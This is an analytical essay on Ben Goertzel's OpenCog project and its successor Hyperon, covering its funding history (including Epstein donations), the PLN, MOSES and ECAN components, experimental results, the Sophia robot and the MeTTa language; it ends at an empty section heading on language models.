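# The OpenCog Foundation: Ben Goertzel's open-source AGI project and its successor, Hyperon

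## How OpenCog was founded, funded and governed

OpenCog is an open-source project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI researcher, started it in 2008 with backing from his own company, Novamente, and from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the future of advanced AI. The OpenCog Foundation, which Goertzel chairs, supports the code. A rewrite called Hyperon has since replaced the first version, OpenCog Classic.

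Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. An AGI, on this view, is an AI that can achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, at or above the human level. "Narrow AI", by contrast, does well within one domain. Goertzel's 2013 grant proposal, *Creating Robots with Toddler-Level Intelligence Using the OpenCog AGI Architecture*, gives as examples Google's search and advertising engines, IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and the chess computer Deep Blue, which could beat the world chess champion but do nothing else.

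The definition doesn't specify how many goals or how complex an environment would be enough. This didn't matter in 2008, because no system came close. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man had offered a definition or a test. The society then reviewed the evidence. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The society's objection is fair, but Goertzel's definition would not settle whether Astra is AGI either.

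### From Webmind to an open codebase

OpenCog was Goertzel's third attempt to build a thinking machine. *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014), by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, describes the project's history. A research group at Intelligenesis, later called Webmind, built the Webmind AI Engine between 1997 and 2001. Novamente worked on its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, from 2001 to 2008. Next came CogPrime, the design for a whole mind that Goertzel intended OpenCog to implement.

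Webmind was a dot-com company. *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, an undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, puts its staff at more than 120. The company ran out of money when the bubble burst. In the same year, Goertzel founded Novamente, a smaller company that relied on contracts for income. *Ben Goertzel* (2008), a profile from that September, describes a firm of some twenty people whose past and present clients included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, the US Centers for Disease Control and the virtual-worlds studio Electric Sheep. The profile also describes Novamente's virtual characters as "powered by Artificial General Intelligence technology", although no such technology existed yet by Goertzel's own definition.

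In 2008 Novamente released part of its engine's source code, which became OpenCog. The handover was gradual, and during the first summer a student, Cesar Maracondes, was still moving the project's probabilistic reasoning system out of the proprietary codebase, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008). Novamente also kept its closed product. A biography from the period, UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, credits him with both the open framework and the proprietary engine. OpenCog's licence, the GNU Affero General Public License, lets anyone copy, alter and run the code, provided they share their changes with those who use it, including people who use it over a network.

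The same circle of people helped name the field and started its annual conference. The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, but it did not catch on. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it as the title for a collection of essays that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin. That book, which Goertzel dates to 2005, popularized the term. A workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, followed in 2006, and the first Conference on Artificial General Intelligence met in Memphis in March 2008, within weeks of OpenCog's launch. Goertzel and Bruce Klein were its lead organizers. The conference has met every year since, and the AGI Society, a Delaware nonprofit registered in 2011, now runs it.

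### The partnership with the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, sponsored OpenCog. The Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008), a newsletter from its executive director Tyler Emerson, opens with OpenCog as the Institute's own long-term initiative, a common platform on which researchers could build "beneficial" AGI together. The Institute was an odd sponsor for a project that gives AGI code away, because it is best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

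Emerson conceded that open-source development carries obvious risks as systems become more intelligent, and reported that the Institute's staff were analysing them. He also cited a paper by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who thought a broad community of developers could provide oversight that a small, closed team could not. Emerson argued for going ahead in the meantime because he expected early OpenCog to fall so far short of AGI that the deeper ethical problems would arise only later. He was right about the system's early capabilities.

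According to *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's early wiki, the Institute began funding two developers in January 2008. Gustavo Gama was a full-time systems engineer, and Joel Pitt was a part-time AI programmer finishing a doctorate. David Hart, the Institute's director of open source projects, managed the work with Goertzel. The wiki's sponsor list names the Institute as the major source of money and Novamente as the major source of personnel. The newsletter, the wiki page and Goertzel's later account do not state how much the Institute contributed.

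Two developers were still a significant commitment for an organization of that size. *SIAI An Examination*, an analysis of the Institute's tax filings posted on the forum Less Wrong in 2011, found that three donors gave about $323,000 in 2007, most of the Institute's public support that year. One of them, the investor Peter Thiel, gave $125,000. In 2008, the year OpenCog started, the Institute spent more than it took in, which happened in no other year the analysis covers. The analyst attributed this to the Institute spending a surplus from 2007.

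Goertzel also became the Singularity Institute's Director of Research, a title that has caused confusion ever since. His Lifeboat biography says he was responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) writes that he took the title while the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he never directed any other research there. By his account, other people ran the rest of the research, and they and he occasionally discussed working in a more unified way but never did so.

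Goertzel's post criticizing the Institute played down his old tie to it, and the Institute's people later played it down further. They stressed that he had never drawn a salary from them, that he had long opposed their ideas about AI risk, and that funding his project had been Emerson's idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's co-founder and leading theorist, said of the arrangement that he and Goertzel each considered the other mostly harmless. The two accounts differ in warmth, but both describe Goertzel as the head of one sponsored project, although his title made him sound like the head of the Institute's research.

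The support faded when Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. According to Goertzel, the Institute decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus, and after a delay he gave up his title, which no longer matched any real role. He stayed on as an adviser and wrote that the Institute had been "quite good to me, overall". He does not say that the quarrel over risk ended the funding. The Institute already expected AGI projects to kill everyone, or held much the same view, when it began funding OpenCog, so the change of director seems a more likely reason for the break.

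### Google, Hong Kong and Jeffrey Epstein

Google was the first outside backer. In the summer of 2008 it paid eleven students, through its Summer of Code programme, to work under mentors from OpenCog and a sister project in bioinformatics. It supported OpenCog again in 2009. The funding produced useful software but could not pay for a permanent team.

Larger sums came from Hong Kong, where Goertzel lived for much of the 2010s. He was chief scientist there at Hanson Robotics, the maker of the humanoid robot Sophia, and the company came to use and support OpenCog. He also worked on OpenCog at Hong Kong Polytechnic University with government research grants. For these grants, a private donor had to put up a tenth of the money before the government would add the rest, so a gift of $25,000 could bring in another $225,000.

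One such donor was Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In 2001, before OpenCog existed, Epstein paid for a one-year research fellowship for Goertzel at the University of New Mexico, worth about $100,000. Goertzel told The Beachcomber, a local newspaper, that the money saved him from having to get a day job (*After Epstein*, 2026).

After the US Justice Department released Epstein's files, Mycroft reviewed nearly 800 pages of them for the South China Morning Post article *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*. He found that Epstein had provided at least $113,000 for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015, and that this helped Goertzel get at least HK$8.9 million in government grants. Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026) converts the grant total to about $1.14 million. Mycroft also reported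 that no evidence connects Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, an essay reconstructed mostly from the released emails, Goertzel lists Epstein's gifts, puts the total at about $360,000 over the years, and expresses deep regret for having dealt with Epstein at all. The gifts include $20,000 in 2013, $45,000 in 2014 and $35,000 in 2015 to meet the matching requirement for OpenCog grants. Others went to a conference, an AI laboratory in Ethiopia and longevity research. He also recalls a gift of about $50,000 for six months' work on *Engineering General Intelligence*.

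Goertzel writes in his summary that about $100,000 of the total came after Epstein's sentencing in 2008 and the rest before, but the list below it shows $100,000 in 2001 and about $260,000 from 2009 to 2016. OpenCog did not exist before 2008, so every listed gift that could have helped it came after the conviction. Goertzel says that he believed Epstein's account of the case and did not look into it. He also told The Beachcomber that the proceedings were not widely reported at the time, but the newspaper found 2008 coverage by the New York Times, the Guardian, CBS News and others.

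Goertzel calls Epstein's money "pretty trivial" compared with the perhaps $50 million that his AI projects raised from all sources over seventeen years. It was under one per cent of that total, but it seems to have mattered more to OpenCog in Hong Kong. If the nine-to-one matching rule applied throughout, HK$8.9 million in government money required roughly $127,000 in private gifts. The three matching donations on Goertzel's list total $100,000, so Epstein seems to have supplied most of the private share.

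Epstein gave no fortune, though his publicists implied that he had. A press release of November 2013 called him the backer of "the first free thinking robots". Goertzel wrote to Epstein that he kept receiving congratulations on a windfall and had to disappoint people. The 2013 proposal for toddler-level robots was one of several requests for money. Another, for $25,000, followed in 2015, after allegations against Epstein had returned to the news.

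### SingularityNET and the present arrangement

In 2017 Goertzel and others founded SingularityNET, a network on which developers can offer AI services and take payment in a cryptocurrency token. It raised about $36 million by selling tokens to the public that December. OpenCog was a founding member, and SingularityNET became a main supporter of its development, including the work on Hyperon. With this support, Goertzel no longer had to look for a donor willing to put up a tenth of the next grant. But when an organization holds much of its wealth in its own token, the amount of research it can afford rises and falls with the token's price.

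In 2024 SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, and the partners agreed to merge their tokens into one. CUDOS, a network that sells computing power, joined later that year, and Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025. The price of the shared token now affects SingularityNET's budget. TrueAGI, a separate company connected to the same people, aims to sell Hyperon-based systems to businesses, much as Novamente once sold its engine.

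Goertzel heads both OpenCog and its main backer, SingularityNET. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as chief executive of SingularityNET and as chairman of the OpenCog Foundation, the AGI Society and the futurist nonprofit Humanity+. A later biography, TWIML AI's *Ben Goertzel*, lists him as head of the SingularityNET Foundation, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society. His roles also overlapped in 2008, when he led OpenCog while running one of its two sponsors and holding a title at the other. In 2011 and 2013, some of Epstein's gifts reached his research through Humanity+.

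None of this is improper in itself, and small research fields often depend on one energetic fundraiser. But Goertzel publicly argues for OpenCog on the grounds that AGI should be both open and decentralized, and the project is more open than decentralized. Anyone who dislikes its direction can copy the code and leave, while decisions about which work to fund have remained much more centralized around Goertzel.

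## The first OpenCog: design, applications and results

OpenCog Classic consists of a shared memory called the AtomSpace and several programs that read and write to it. Goertzel's CogPrime design assigns each program a different kind of knowledge to handle. A probabilistic reasoner handles facts, an evolutionary algorithm learns procedures, and a system modelled on an economy chooses which parts of memory to work on next. The same design also appears in some papers as OpenCogPrime or PrimeAGI.

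### The AtomSpace

The AtomSpace is a graph of nodes and links, both called atoms. Nodes stand for things and concepts, and links for the relations between them. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019) gives the example that a sparrow is a bird, which OpenCog records with a node for "sparrow", a node for "bird" and an inheritance link from sparrow to bird. A link can join more than two nodes, so a single link can express that Anna gave Bob a book.

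OpenCog stores rules and programs in the same graph as facts. A rule is a piece of graph with variables, such as "if X is a bird, then X has feathers". The software searches the graph for anything that fits the "if" part and adds the matching conclusion.

Most knowledge is uncertain, so atoms can carry a truth value with two numbers. Strength is the estimated probability that a statement is true, and confidence reflects how much evidence supports that estimate. A coin that lands heads once in two tosses and a coin that lands heads 1,000 times in 2,000 both have a strength of 0.5 for "heads", but the second estimate has much higher confidence. OpenCog's reasoning system can calculate confidence in several ways. One simple formula, from Pei Wang's rival system NARS, is n/(n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is a constant. If k is 10, two tosses give a confidence of 0.17 and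 2,000 tosses give 0.995. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) compares NARS with OpenCog's reasoning system.

Nodes have strengths too. The strength of "cat" is its base rate, the probability that a randomly chosen object is a cat. The base rate depends on the context. "Cat" has a higher base rate than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life, but a lower one in cosmology. Goertzel concedes that a single default context for the whole system is fairly arbitrary and not often useful. A person or another part of the software has to set the context before the reasoning starts.

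### Reasoning: Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is OpenCog's reasoning system. Each PLN rule has a pattern, which specifies which statements combine into which conclusion, and a formula, which calculates the conclusion's truth value. In deduction, for example, "A is B" and "B is C" combine into "A is C".

The formula for its strength follows from splitting A into the part that lies inside B and the part that lies outside it:

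P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|A and not B)

The premises supply P(B|A), but they don't reveal how common C is among the As inside B, or among the As outside it. PLN fills both gaps with an assumption: once it is settled whether something is a B, being an A makes no further difference to whether it is a C. The As inside B then have the same share of Cs as B in general, and the As outside B have the same share as everything else outside B. With s for strength, this gives the rule that Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, derive:

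s(AC) = s(AB)s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))(s(C) − s(B)s(BC))/(1 − s(B))

Suppose that 80% of As are Bs and 90% of Bs are Cs, and that Bs make up 30% of the context and Cs make up 40%. The As that are Bs contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the strength of the conclusion "A is C". Among things that are not Bs, the proportion of Cs is (0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.13/0.7, or about 0.186. The 20% of As that are not Bs therefore add about 0.2 × 0.186 = 0.037, which brings the strength to about 0.757.

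The inputs must also be consistent with each other. In this example, As can make up at most 37.5% of the context, because 80% of As are Bs and Bs make up only 30% of the context.

PLN's result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Penguins are birds and most birds fly, but penguins don't, and no formula that uses only the two premises and the base rates can detect this exception. The inputs in the worked example also don't determine the answer. If As make up 10% of the context, the true share of As that are Cs could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, but PLN returns 0.757 in every case.

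Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge this. They defend 0.757 as the average over all the arrangements of A, B and C that fit the premises, if every arrangement is equally likely. That is a theorem, and a reasonable starting point for a system that knows nothing else. But human concepts are not random sets, so the book offers a second formula that treats concepts as compact shapes, such as circles, in a space of features. Goertzel's later version of this formula gives 0.72 for the same premises. He calls the circle assumption crude and the independence assumption "arguably even more crude".

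He also points out that Bayesian networks, a standard tool for probabilistic reasoning, rely on independence assumptions too. But their users choose or learn those assumptions for each problem, while PLN's default formula applies to any three concepts until someone supplies better information.

With little extra machinery, PLN can also perform induction, which generalizes from shared examples, and abduction, which guesses from shared properties. For both, it reverses a link with Bayes' rule, turning "B is A" into "A is B", and then applies deduction. A rule engine chains these steps, either forward from known facts or backward from a question.

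### Learning and attention: MOSES and ECAN

MOSES, short for Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search, learns small programs by variation and selection. A user supplies examples and a way of scoring programs, such as the share of patients a program classifies correctly. MOSES keeps a population of candidates, picks a promising one and tries many small changes to it. It then simplifies the best variants, returns them to the population and starts again from another candidate. Searching around several starting points reduces the risk of ending with the first passable program. In genetics, a resulting program might be "gene variant 1 is present, or variant 2 is absent and variant 3 is present".

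ECAN, the Economic Attention Network, helps PLN choose among a rapidly growing number of possible premises. A memory with 1,000 links contains nearly a million ordered pairs of premises, and every conclusion adds another link. ECAN assigns each atom two numbers, treated as balances in an artificial currency, for its short-term and long-term importance. Its equations add "wages" when an atom proves useful, deduct "rent", and spread some of the atom's short-term importance to related atoms. PLN draws its premises preferentially from the atoms with the highest short-term balances, which form the "attentional focus".

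### Cognitive synergy

Each of these methods gets stuck on some problems. Cognitive synergy is the hypothesis that different learning and reasoning methods can help each other when stuck, provided they share one memory. Sharing lets one program read and use another's half-finished search. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel therefore calls for algorithms that can access one another's internal states.

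*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describes a simple case in which MOSES searches for a procedure to achieve a goal but can't find one with high confidence. PLN then uses stored facts to reach an answer another way.

Evolutionary learning can also help logical inference. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) imagines a system that has concluded that Bob is nice and needs to know whether Bob is helpful. A direct chain of logical inferences may be long and require a lot of computation. It may take less computation to translate "Bob is nice" into a form that evolutionary learning can use, let that process find its version of "Bob is helpful", and translate the result back into logic. On this account, synergy exists when the indirect route often takes much less computation than the direct one.

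The paper also defines a process as stuck when it has no next step that it can confidently expect to bring the system much closer to its goals. Goertzel then measures the synergy between two processes by how often exactly one of them is stuck.

This measure of synergy seems too generous. A chess program and a weather model get stuck on different problems, so they would score well even if neither could help the other. The comparison of effort captures the idea much better, since it includes the effort of translation. Goertzel also conjectures that the two processes need to be similar enough to use each other's unfinished work, but not so similar that they get stuck on the same problems. He offers no proof, and describes his arguments for synergy in OpenCog as "somewhat 'hand-wavy'".

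### Genomes and images

Goertzel's team designed OpenCog to control characters in virtual worlds and, later, robots. *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation* (Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues, 2014) gives the medium-term goal as a system roughly comparable to a young child in a virtual or robotic preschool. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) helped an agent learn to play fetch in a simple virtual world. The most detailed numerical results, however, come from biomedical data.

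*Advanced AI for Longevity Genomics*, an undated and unpublished set of slides by Goertzel, is among the US Justice Department's Epstein files and describes two studies. In the larger one, he and Mike Duncan applied MOSES to the genomes of 783 people aged 80 or over, 397 of them healthy and 386 chronically ill. MOSES evolved programs to tell the two groups apart, using four fifths of the sample for training and the rest for testing. The programs classified an average of 85.1% of the test group correctly, compared with about 51% if everyone had been labelled healthy.

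This is a good result if it holds up. Accuracy on the training data was only slightly higher, at 86.0%, so the programs had not simply memorized their examples. But the programs used 130 genetic variants on average, which makes them hard to interpret. They were also tested on subjects from the same collection as the training subjects, which is less demanding than testing them on a separate group of patients.

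The smaller study compared 17 people aged 110 or over with 230 healthy women from the first sample. Five programs, one of which consisted of a single genetic variant, classified the test subjects perfectly. This should have been a warning sign, because the oldest subjects' genomes came from Stanford and the others from the Scripps research institute, and the Stanford genomes had almost 30% more recorded variants per person. The single variant is also very rare in reference populations, at about 0.2% of gene copies or less. MOSES may well have learned to detect which laboratory a genome came from rather than who was long-lived. Goertzel's summary slide nevertheless presents the results as evidence that MOSES works even when one group is much smaller than the other.

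OpenCog's developers also combined MOSES with PLN. MOSES had found that high activity of the gene LY96 seemed to distinguish people in their nineties from a comparison group. Other research had linked high activity of the gene TBK1 to longer life, and the team entered this link with a strength of 0.3 and a confidence of 0.7. PLN then compared the two genes using the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do. LY96 belonged to 25 categories and TBK1 to 34, and they shared several, including inflammatory response and innate immune response. The team aimed to infer from this similarity that high LY96 activity also goes with long life.

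The reasoning is easy to follow, which is an advantage of logic over a black-box classifier, but the evidence is weak because one of the shared categories, "protein binding", covers a very large number of genes. A biologist could treat the output as a hypothesis to test. Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues (2015) call this kind of work speculative in their title, *Speculative scientific inference via synergetic combination of probabilistic logic*. They present their own example as a case study of synergy, with PLN generalizing patterns that MOSES found in gene-activity data.

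*Semantic Image Retrieval by Uniting Deep Neural Networks and Cognitive Architectures* (2018) describes a system that uses another part of OpenCog. Neural networks detected the objects in a set of images, and the researchers stored the descriptions in the AtomSpace. A query such as "a vase on a table" became a pattern with variables, which OpenCog matched against the stored descriptions. This combination is sensible because neural networks recognize objects well and a graph makes the relations between them easy to query. But the researchers left out graded truth values, so the system served mainly as a searchable graph with some logical rules.

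### Sophia

Far more people heard of OpenCog through Hanson Robotics' robot Sophia than through this research. Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship in October 2017, while Goertzel was still Hanson's chief scientist.

Three systems ran Sophia's conversations at different times. The robot followed a script for speeches and for some interviews with questions agreed in advance. In most other conversations, it used a chatbot that chose among prepared response templates and had limited ability to use context. The third system was OpenCog, which Goertzel described as still mostly a research project. Hanson Robotics describes Sophia's interactions as a mix of automatically generated responses and lines by the company's writers.

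The chatbot's limits showed when people asked follow-up questions. In an interview published by the World Economic Forum (2017), Sophia said it loved human beings. When asked whether it had once threatened to kill all humans, it answered that it was "full of human wisdom with only the purest altruistic intentions". This is what one would expect from a template triggered by the word "humans", although it also sounds evasive.

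In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, attacked Sophia's presentation and, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* (2018), criticized the media for covering "Potemkin AI". In a later post, quoted by The Daily Dot, he called Sophia a puppet with "zero understanding of what it says" and complained that many people were being deceived. The Verge reported that many researchers and journalists had also tried to explain that the robot was less sophisticated than its presentation implied.

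Goertzel told Business Insider that he disagreed with LeCun and had never pretended that Sophia was close to human-level intelligence. He openly described the scripts and the chatbot, and countered that people had abused Facebook to spread Russian propaganda. He had already conceded the main point two months earlier in The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017). There he defended the robot as a work of art and the illusion as a way to encourage the public.

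LeCun was right about the performances, and the point about Facebook doesn't refute his criticism. Goertzel deserves credit for his candour with reporters, but a talking robot with citizenship reaches a much larger audience than an explanation of its software. None of this counts for or against OpenCog's design, because scripts and templates produced most of what the public saw.

### Tests of synergy

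The closest thing to a test of cognitive synergy is a pair of experiments on whether ECAN helps PLN. In 2014 Harrigan and colleagues tried the combination on two standard problems. One was to estimate who in a small group of friends is likely to have cancer, given who smokes and who is friends with whom. PLN gave probabilities of 0.62 for Edward and 0.50 for Anna, while Markov logic networks, an established method that also combines logic with probability, gave 0.75 and 0.65. The other was to sort research papers into categories. For this problem, Harrigan and colleagues report that human raters agree 72% of the time and that Markov logic scores about 66%, but they give no score for PLN.

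ECAN added little on either problem. The authors suggested that attention would matter more if memory contained a lot of irrelevant information. Two years later, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*. They added random smokers to the cancer problem, each with five random associates. PLN reasoned forward from the facts, five steps at a time. Whenever it reached a surprising conclusion, the software raised the importance of the atoms involved, and ECAN spread some of that importance to related atoms.

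This time ECAN helped a great deal. With it, the average time PLN took to reach the right conclusions over 100 runs stayed roughly level as the team added more irrelevant people. Without ECAN, PLN failed to find those conclusions once there was any appreciable noise.

The team deserves credit for publishing the disappointing result and for stating the new prediction before testing it. But the experiment gives cognitive synergy only modest support. The researchers adjusted ECAN during the experiment, and one of their changes was to cap the attentional focus at 30 atoms. They also compared ECAN with no guidance, which almost any sensible method of ignoring irrelevant people would beat. PLN had reasoned backward from the question in 2014, and doing so here would probably have avoided most of those people without ECAN.

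Even a flawless version of the experiment would have tested only two processes, on what the researchers call a toy problem. The hypothesis concerns a whole mind, in which reasoning, program learning, attention and concept formation help one another make progress. A proper test would run the full system on a range of hard tasks, switch off the cooperation between processes, and measure how much performance falls. Neither experiment did this. Goertzel wrote in his paper on synergy that even the cooperation between OpenCog's two methods of forming new concepts had not yet been studied systematically.

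The noisy cancer problem also showed that unguided reasoning scaled poorly. Without ECAN, PLN could be sidetracked by the problem's many fictional smokers. Eight years earlier, in 2008, Goertzel and colleagues had listed reasoning over "at least billions of premises" among PLN's requirements, and judged that PLN met its requirements adequately on the evidence so far.

The software was also awkward to work with. Goertzel acknowledged that each cognitive process had its own implementation, "for a mix of fundamental and historical reasons". Parts of a process might be inside the AtomSpace while others ran as separate programs outside it, an arrangement poorly suited to methods that need to use each other's intermediate results. The team intended to move all the core processes into the AtomSpace eventually.

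The AtomSpace was also a poor match for ordinary databases. Databases gain much of their speed by predicting which data a program will need next, usually data it used recently or data stored nearby. Andre Luiz de Senna, a lead developer of the original AtomSpace, explains in *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) that requests to an AtomSpace don't follow these patterns. As a result, standard methods for caching data and spreading work across machines tend to perform badly.

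## Hyperon: the rewrite and its rivalry with large language models

By about 2020, several OpenCog developers wanted to rebuild the software almost from scratch. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel and thirteen co-authors say this was mainly because OpenCog Classic scaled badly and was hard to use.

Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov had connected OpenCog to Torch, a deep learning library, to apply logic and neural networks to the same problem. OpenCog turned out to be considerably slower than modern neural network software, especially software running on graphics chips.

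Goertzel also had a mathematical reason for the rewrite. When the pandemic cut back his travel in 2020, he convinced himself that two basic operations on a graph could approximate logical reasoning, evolutionary learning and attention allocation. The operations are folding, which collapses a structure into a result, as when a program adds up a list of numbers, and unfolding, which builds a structure from a starting point. If he is right, making these two operations fast would speed up every part of the system. He supports the idea with theory but gives no timings.

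Hyperon kept the central plan of Classic, in which PLN, MOSES and ECAN share one AtomSpace and support one another when one makes no progress. Linas Vepstas, who wrote Classic's pattern matcher, went on developing the older system. His matcher had started as a search tool and become close to a programming language, able to change the graph during a search. The Hyperon team call this a reasonable design, but they limited their own matcher to searching and put the program logic into a new language, MeTTa.

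### A small MeTTa program

MeTTa is short for Meta Type Talk. This program stores two facts and works out a third:

```
(Parent Tom Bob)
(Parent Bob Ann)
! (match &self
    (, (Parent $x $y) (Parent $y $z))
    (Grandparent $x $z))
```

The first two lines go into the AtomSpace as facts. The exclamation mark makes the interpreter run the next expression immediately instead of storing it. `match` starts a search, and `&self` refers to the AtomSpace that holds the program. Names beginning with a dollar sign are variables. The comma joins two patterns that must both fit with the same value for `$y`. The last line is a template for the answer.

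The interpreter first looks for facts that fit `(Parent $x $y)` and finds both. If `$x` is Tom and `$y` is Bob, the second pattern becomes `(Parent Bob $z)`, which fits the second fact when `$z` is Ann. If `$x` is Bob and `$y` is Ann, the second pattern becomes `(Parent Ann $z)`, which fits neither fact. The program therefore returns one result, `(Grandparent Tom Ann)`. It doesn't store this result unless the programmer adds an instruction to store it.

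MeTTa differs from a database in that its function definitions are also atoms. For example, `(= (green $x) (frog $x))` reduces the question of whether something is green to whether it is a frog. To find out whether Fritz is green, the interpreter searches the AtomSpace for an equation whose left side matches `(green Fritz)`, finds this one and evaluates `(frog Fritz)`. Another program can look up the same equation with `match`, delete it and replace it with a different one. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (Goertzel, 2021) models MeTTa programs as rewrite rules stored in the graph that they rewrite.

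Classic also kept rules in its graph, written in a notation called Atomese, but large parts of its reasoning and learning methods were ordinary code that the system could not examine. The Hyperon team want to write PLN, MOSES and ECAN in MeTTa. A reasoning process could then inspect its own rules and try alternatives.

But some atoms, which the team call "grounded", are wrappers around code in another language, which a MeTTa program can run but can't read or rewrite. Arithmetic, neural networks and `match` itself all work this way. To improve itself, the system also needs a way to identify which rule changes are improvements, and this is surely harder than making the changes.

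The language's flexibility has caused trouble too. Adam Vandervorst, one of its developers, recalls a programmer who had used the comma to mean a pair. The team then gave the comma the special meaning it has in the program above, and the programmer's code broke.

Goertzel had once decided that serious AGI researchers should resist inventing programming languages, because he thought too many had found after thirty years that they had spent most of their careers on the language. He defends MeTTa on the grounds that his team had already built several prototypes and knew what they needed from a language.

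### What exists and what doesn't

Hyperon Alpha 1, the first alpha version of the whole framework, came out in November 2025, according to IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025). It appears to be the latest release of the framework as a whole. Developers can also install the main MeTTa interpreter as a Python package by following the instructions in *hyperon experimental*.

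When it announced the alpha, the ASI Alliance described "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks" as fast and promised later modules for denser workloads. Searching a graph for a few matching facts is a sparse task, while neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, which is a dense one. The team had therefore not yet solved the problem Potapov and Bogdanov ran into with Torch.

An AtomSpace on one computer can hold only what fits in that computer's memory, so the team designed a distributed AtomSpace that spreads the graph over several machines. It uses two existing databases, MongoDB for the properties of atoms, such as their names, and Redis for the connections between them. A request for every link that points to "cat" goes to Redis, while a search for names that match a spelling pattern goes to MongoDB. A small local AtomSpace would keep the atoms a program currently needs on the machine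 running that program.

The prototype described in 2023 ran on five servers and held 300 million atoms. Andre Luiz de Senna, who led the work, tested it with simple AI algorithms and called the response time for typical queries "encouraging", but gave no times. The local AtomSpace and automatic scaling were still only planned. In 2026, Goertzel wrote in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that Hyperon now had a scalable infrastructure for running all its kinds of AI on networks of powerful machines, but he gave no figures either.

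Running Hyperon on machines with no common owner is further off. The 2023 plan was to bring the necessary tools to full production between 2023 and 2025. But ASI:Chain, the blockchain now intended for this purpose, was only a test network for developers in November 2025, and in his 2026 essay Goertzel still described it as coming soon.

MORK, the MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel, is meant to make Hyperon fast on a single machine. It keeps atoms in a prefix tree, which stores shared beginnings only once. For example, `(Parent Tom Bob)` and `(Parent Tom Liz)` share the branch "Parent Tom", so a search for Tom's children can go straight to that branch. The developers planned to build a virtual machine on top of this database to run many reasoning steps in parallel, then add a full MeTTa interpreter, and finally integrate MORK with the main Hyperon software. Programmers can already build a MORK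 server and a command-line tool from the code published with *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel*. Running MORK across several machines is only a possible later project.

*A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, a paper by MORK's developers, projects that MORK could accelerate important uses "by thousands to millions of times", and compares this to the difference between a crocodile's brain and a human's. It reports no test to support the projection. Its performance targets are more useful because others could check them. A high-end workstation should handle more than a billion atoms without running out of memory or hanging for hours, and performance should keep rising as the software uses more of a 128-core machine.

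The one measured speed-up comes from PeTTa, a related project that translates MeTTa into the logic programming language Prolog. In *MeTTa language transpiler*, Hammer reports that PeTTa runs on average about 500 times as fast as the older Hyperon interpreter, or more. He promised that replicable benchmarks would follow. Without details of the test programs and hardware, the figure mainly shows how slow the older interpreter was.

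PRIMUS, which Goertzel presented in a white paper in late 2025, is the current design for a whole mind, as CogPrime was for Classic. According to MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, PRIMUS uses repeating cognitive loops to guide goals and find patterns, with every tool working in one shared memory. A reader's summary, Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, describes two ways of adding neural networks. The simpler one wraps an existing network so the rest of the system can query it like an AtomSpace. The other stores the network's numbers inside MORK's data structure.

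Many of the parts PRIMUS needs exist in early form, but the complete system does not. In spring 2026, Goertzel wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that he and his colleagues were still working to build a full human-level architecture on the new infrastructure. The closest system is OmegaClaw, an agent that adds Hyperon's long-term memory and symbolic reasoning to a language model. Goertzel credits OmegaClaw agents with a "remarkable ability" to revise their own code, but this is his impression rather than a test result.

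### The case against language models

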